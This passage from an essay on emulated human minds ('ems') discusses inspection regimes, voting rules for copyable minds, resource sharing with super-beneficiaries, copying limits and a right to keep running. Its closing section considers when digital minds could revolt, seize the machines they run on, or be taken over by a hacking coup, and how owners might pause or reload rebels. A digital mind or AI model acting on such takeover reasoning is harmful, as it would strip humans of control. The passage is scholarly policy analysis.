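Bostrom and Shulman come close to the opposite conclusion. They think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold digital minds, including privately owned computers, because an owner could create, imprison and torment minds there without anyone outside noticing. They propose something like child-protection services for digital minds, and rules on copying to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly. They don't think consent is enough protection, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass".

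They propose these ideas very tentatively and offer no evidence that such services would work, so Chomanski's doubts about child protection apply to these services too. Inspection could also do harm, since an official who searches an em's hardware may be reading its thoughts. Bradley and Saad count constant surveillance among the wrongs done to Emma. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the intrusion by using inspectors who forget what they have seen, like those on Shulman's treaty teams.

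A successful em lawyer could probably protect herself by changing agencies, but a spur with an hour to live or a captive on a disconnected machine couldn't. Chomanski accepts that competition would fail emulated animals because they can't sign contracts, and the same is true of badly damaged human ems. These ems need inspectors who search for them without waiting for a customer to hire them, and the inspectors need the legal power to enter any host's machines. A government could grant that power to several rival agencies, so that one corrupt office would find it harder to hide abuse everywhere. But whoever granted the power could also take it away, and a world authority strong enough to do so would be a singleton.

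Voters might keep such an authority honest. Chomanski doubts that they would bother to find out how well it protected ems, but he is thinking of biological voters. Ems who could vote would know a great deal about their own treatment. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list as too conservative and too human, like an update of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But a human-like list mostly suits ems, because they would begin with human minds. Voting is an exception, because it relies on people being hard to copy.

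### One voter, two million votes

Suppose six million voters in an election support one party and four million support the other. An em on the losing side makes 2.1 million copies of itself and runs each for an hour, long enough to vote. If an hour of running time costs $1, the em has won the election for its party for $2.1 million. The other party would learn to do the same, and the result would depend on which side could rent more computers on polling day.

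In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. Each of the 2.1 million copies would then hold less than one two-millionth of a vote, and the party with six million supporters would win. They think that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would accept a rule like this, so it needn't discriminate against digital minds.

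Hanson's alternative is to weight votes by speed, so that a kilo-em has 1,000 times the vote of an em running at human speed. A thousand ems at human speed cost about as much as one kilo-em and would have the same total vote, so nobody could gain votes by dividing the same hardware among many slow copies. But the rule ties political power to spending on computers. The em in the example rented extra hardware, so its 2.1 million copies would still win the election if they ran at human speed.

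The rules also divide power very differently between ems and humans. An example is a world with ten billion biological humans and a trillion kilo-ems, where all the ems are copies of 1,000 people who are no longer biologically alive.

| Voting rule | Humans' share of the vote | Ems' share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | about 1% | about 99% |
| Votes weighted by speed | about 0.001% | over 99.99% |
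| Copies share the original's vote | over 99.99% | about 0.00001% |

A trillion ems with 1,000 votes between them would be practically disenfranchised. Sharing votes works well for copies made last week, but it is much less fair to copies that have spent subjective centuries becoming different people. A minimum voting age of 20 subjective years would stop people from making copies purely to win an election. Working ems wouldn't have to wait long to vote, since kilo-ems would reach that age in about a week.

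A parliament with two chambers might help if all minds elected one, originals elected the other, and both had to approve any change to property law. The United States already gives Wyoming as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. No one knows whether a trillion ems would tolerate a much larger imbalance. Ems would also want elections more often. A vote every four subjective years would mean one every 35 hours for kilo-ems, and biological voters could hardly follow the campaigns.

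### What a majority could fairly claim

Ems could use their votes to ask for money, and they might have a good case. Suppose a government has $1 trillion a year for a basic income, which gives 100 million humans $10,000 each. It then extends the payment to ems, who cost $50 a year to run at human speed. Each new copy can live on its payment if it gets at least $50, so copying can continue until 20 billion recipients share the money. Humans would then get $50 a year too, and starve if they had nothing else. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a government would have to favour humans or restrict copying.

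Dividing the money according to who benefits most would be even worse for humans. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which gives 120 months of life instead of one. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more wellbeing than a human from the same resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarians would seem obliged to give it everything.

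The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper fails to distinguish one being who gains more than a human from many beings who gain more between them. Ems mostly belong in the second group. They are cheap and numerous, and fast ems fit more life into a calendar year, but an hour of em happiness needn't feel better than an hour of ours. Someone who adds up welfare will favour the ems either way, but someone who compares people's claims one at a time may still think a starving human should come before an em who wants a thousandth extra year.

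Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be very rich. If the economy doubled every month for 20 months, it would grow about a million-fold, and 0.01 per cent of it would be about 100 times today's total output.

Getting the majority to keep to the bargain is difficult. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. They see less wrong with shaping a machine's preferences than a child's, because programmers have to give a machine some preferences and may as well choose good ones. That defence is weaker for ems, who already have the values of the people scanned. Engineers could leave those values alone, so they would need a better justification for changing them. Scanning volunteers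 who already respect property would avoid the problem, at least until selection or experience changed their copies' values.

### Limits on copying and a right to keep running

A limit on copying would protect wages as well as elections. In the earlier example with fixed tools, a limit of 1,000 times the original workforce would keep pay at about $6.30 an hour. An em would cost $1 an hour to run, so ems could afford to save.

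The Black Death provides evidence that the number of workers affects their pay. It killed a large part of England's population in the fourteenth century, and wages rose a great deal despite a law of 1351 meant to hold them down. Many employers broke that law because they needed workers. A limit on copying ems would tempt employers to break the law in much the same way. Each hidden copy would earn its owner $5.30 an hour more than it cost, so a million of them in a secret data centre would make a profit of $5.3 million an hour.

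The limit would also leave the country that kept it with far less output than a neighbour without one. In the same example, the neighbour's workforce would grow 460,000-fold, and it would end up with about 73 times the output. The neighbour might then dominate or absorb the country with the limit, but this is conjecture. Rich countries today don't always conquer poor ones, but none has ever pulled so far ahead within a year or two.

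A right to keep running would affect growth more directly, because it would end the use of most spurs. If Ruth is a kilo-em who makes 48 one-hour copies per subjective day, she makes 48,000 copies per calendar day. If each copy had a right to retire at human speed, it would need only a thousandth of Ruth's hardware, but after one calendar day the retired copies together would need 48 times as much as she does. Shulman and Bostrom mention that creators might have to post a bond to cover their offspring's needs. At $1 per subjective hour, a bond for 100 subjective years would come to almost $880,000, which nobody would pay for a short task such as checking a lease.

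Employers would have to use long-lived workers instead, which Hanson estimates would make labour two or three times as expensive. If that halved the growth rate, a country that granted the right would fall behind its rivals as quickly as the country in the earlier example that banned superorganisms. The higher labour cost follows fairly directly from how spurs work, but the effect on growth is much less certain, because bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy might already be limiting growth.

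The right could take a cheaper form. Sandberg asked in Gizmodo whether an em has a right to run in real time, so that it can take part in ordinary human society. A law could guarantee this to any em that had lived for more than, say, a subjective month, and leave shorter-lived copies to the terms they had agreed to. But that would give employers a strong reason to end every copy before it qualified.

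### Property, and reasons to revolt

The main reason to expect property rights to make an em society more stable is that ems with savings would have something to lose if the courts collapsed. If they also owned their hardware, nobody could evict them by raising the rent, and they would have the same interest in secure ownership as biological humans do. This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it on ems, and most ems would own very little. A worker with ten cents an hour left after expenses has much less reason to defend property than a clan that collects a share of a billion wages. The owners might therefore be loyal to the system while most of the population had little stake in it.

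Bostrom and Shulman point out that hacking could let an attacker replace a population of digital minds while leaving its hardware intact. A successful coup among ems might give the attacker a working economy, whereas robbing a human country by force usually destroys much of what it produces. Wider ownership would give more ems a reason to resist such a coup, but it wouldn't reduce what the attacker stood to gain.

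The history of slavery offers some evidence that ems denied rights would have a motive to rebel but would also need the means. In 1791, enslaved people made up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti. They rebelled, and by 1804 they had ended both slavery and French rule. No revolt succeeded in the American South, where enslaved people were usually outnumbered and faced well-armed owners.

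Ems would outnumber humans by far more than the rebels of Saint-Domingue outnumbered their masters, and they would run the power stations and banks. But an owner could pause a rebel instantly or reload it from a file saved before it became angry. Caplan expects owners to breed the anger out altogether. We can only guess which of these would matter most. The danger of revolt seems greatest where ems do skilled work without close supervision, because such workers are the hardest to replace with docile ones and have the best chance of seizing the machines they run on.

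Granting ems rights early would remove much of their motive to revolt. It would also give them lawful ways to take what humans own, since an em majority could vote to tax human property. But if human legislators spent two years debating how to prevent this, kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, would experience the delay as 2,000 years.
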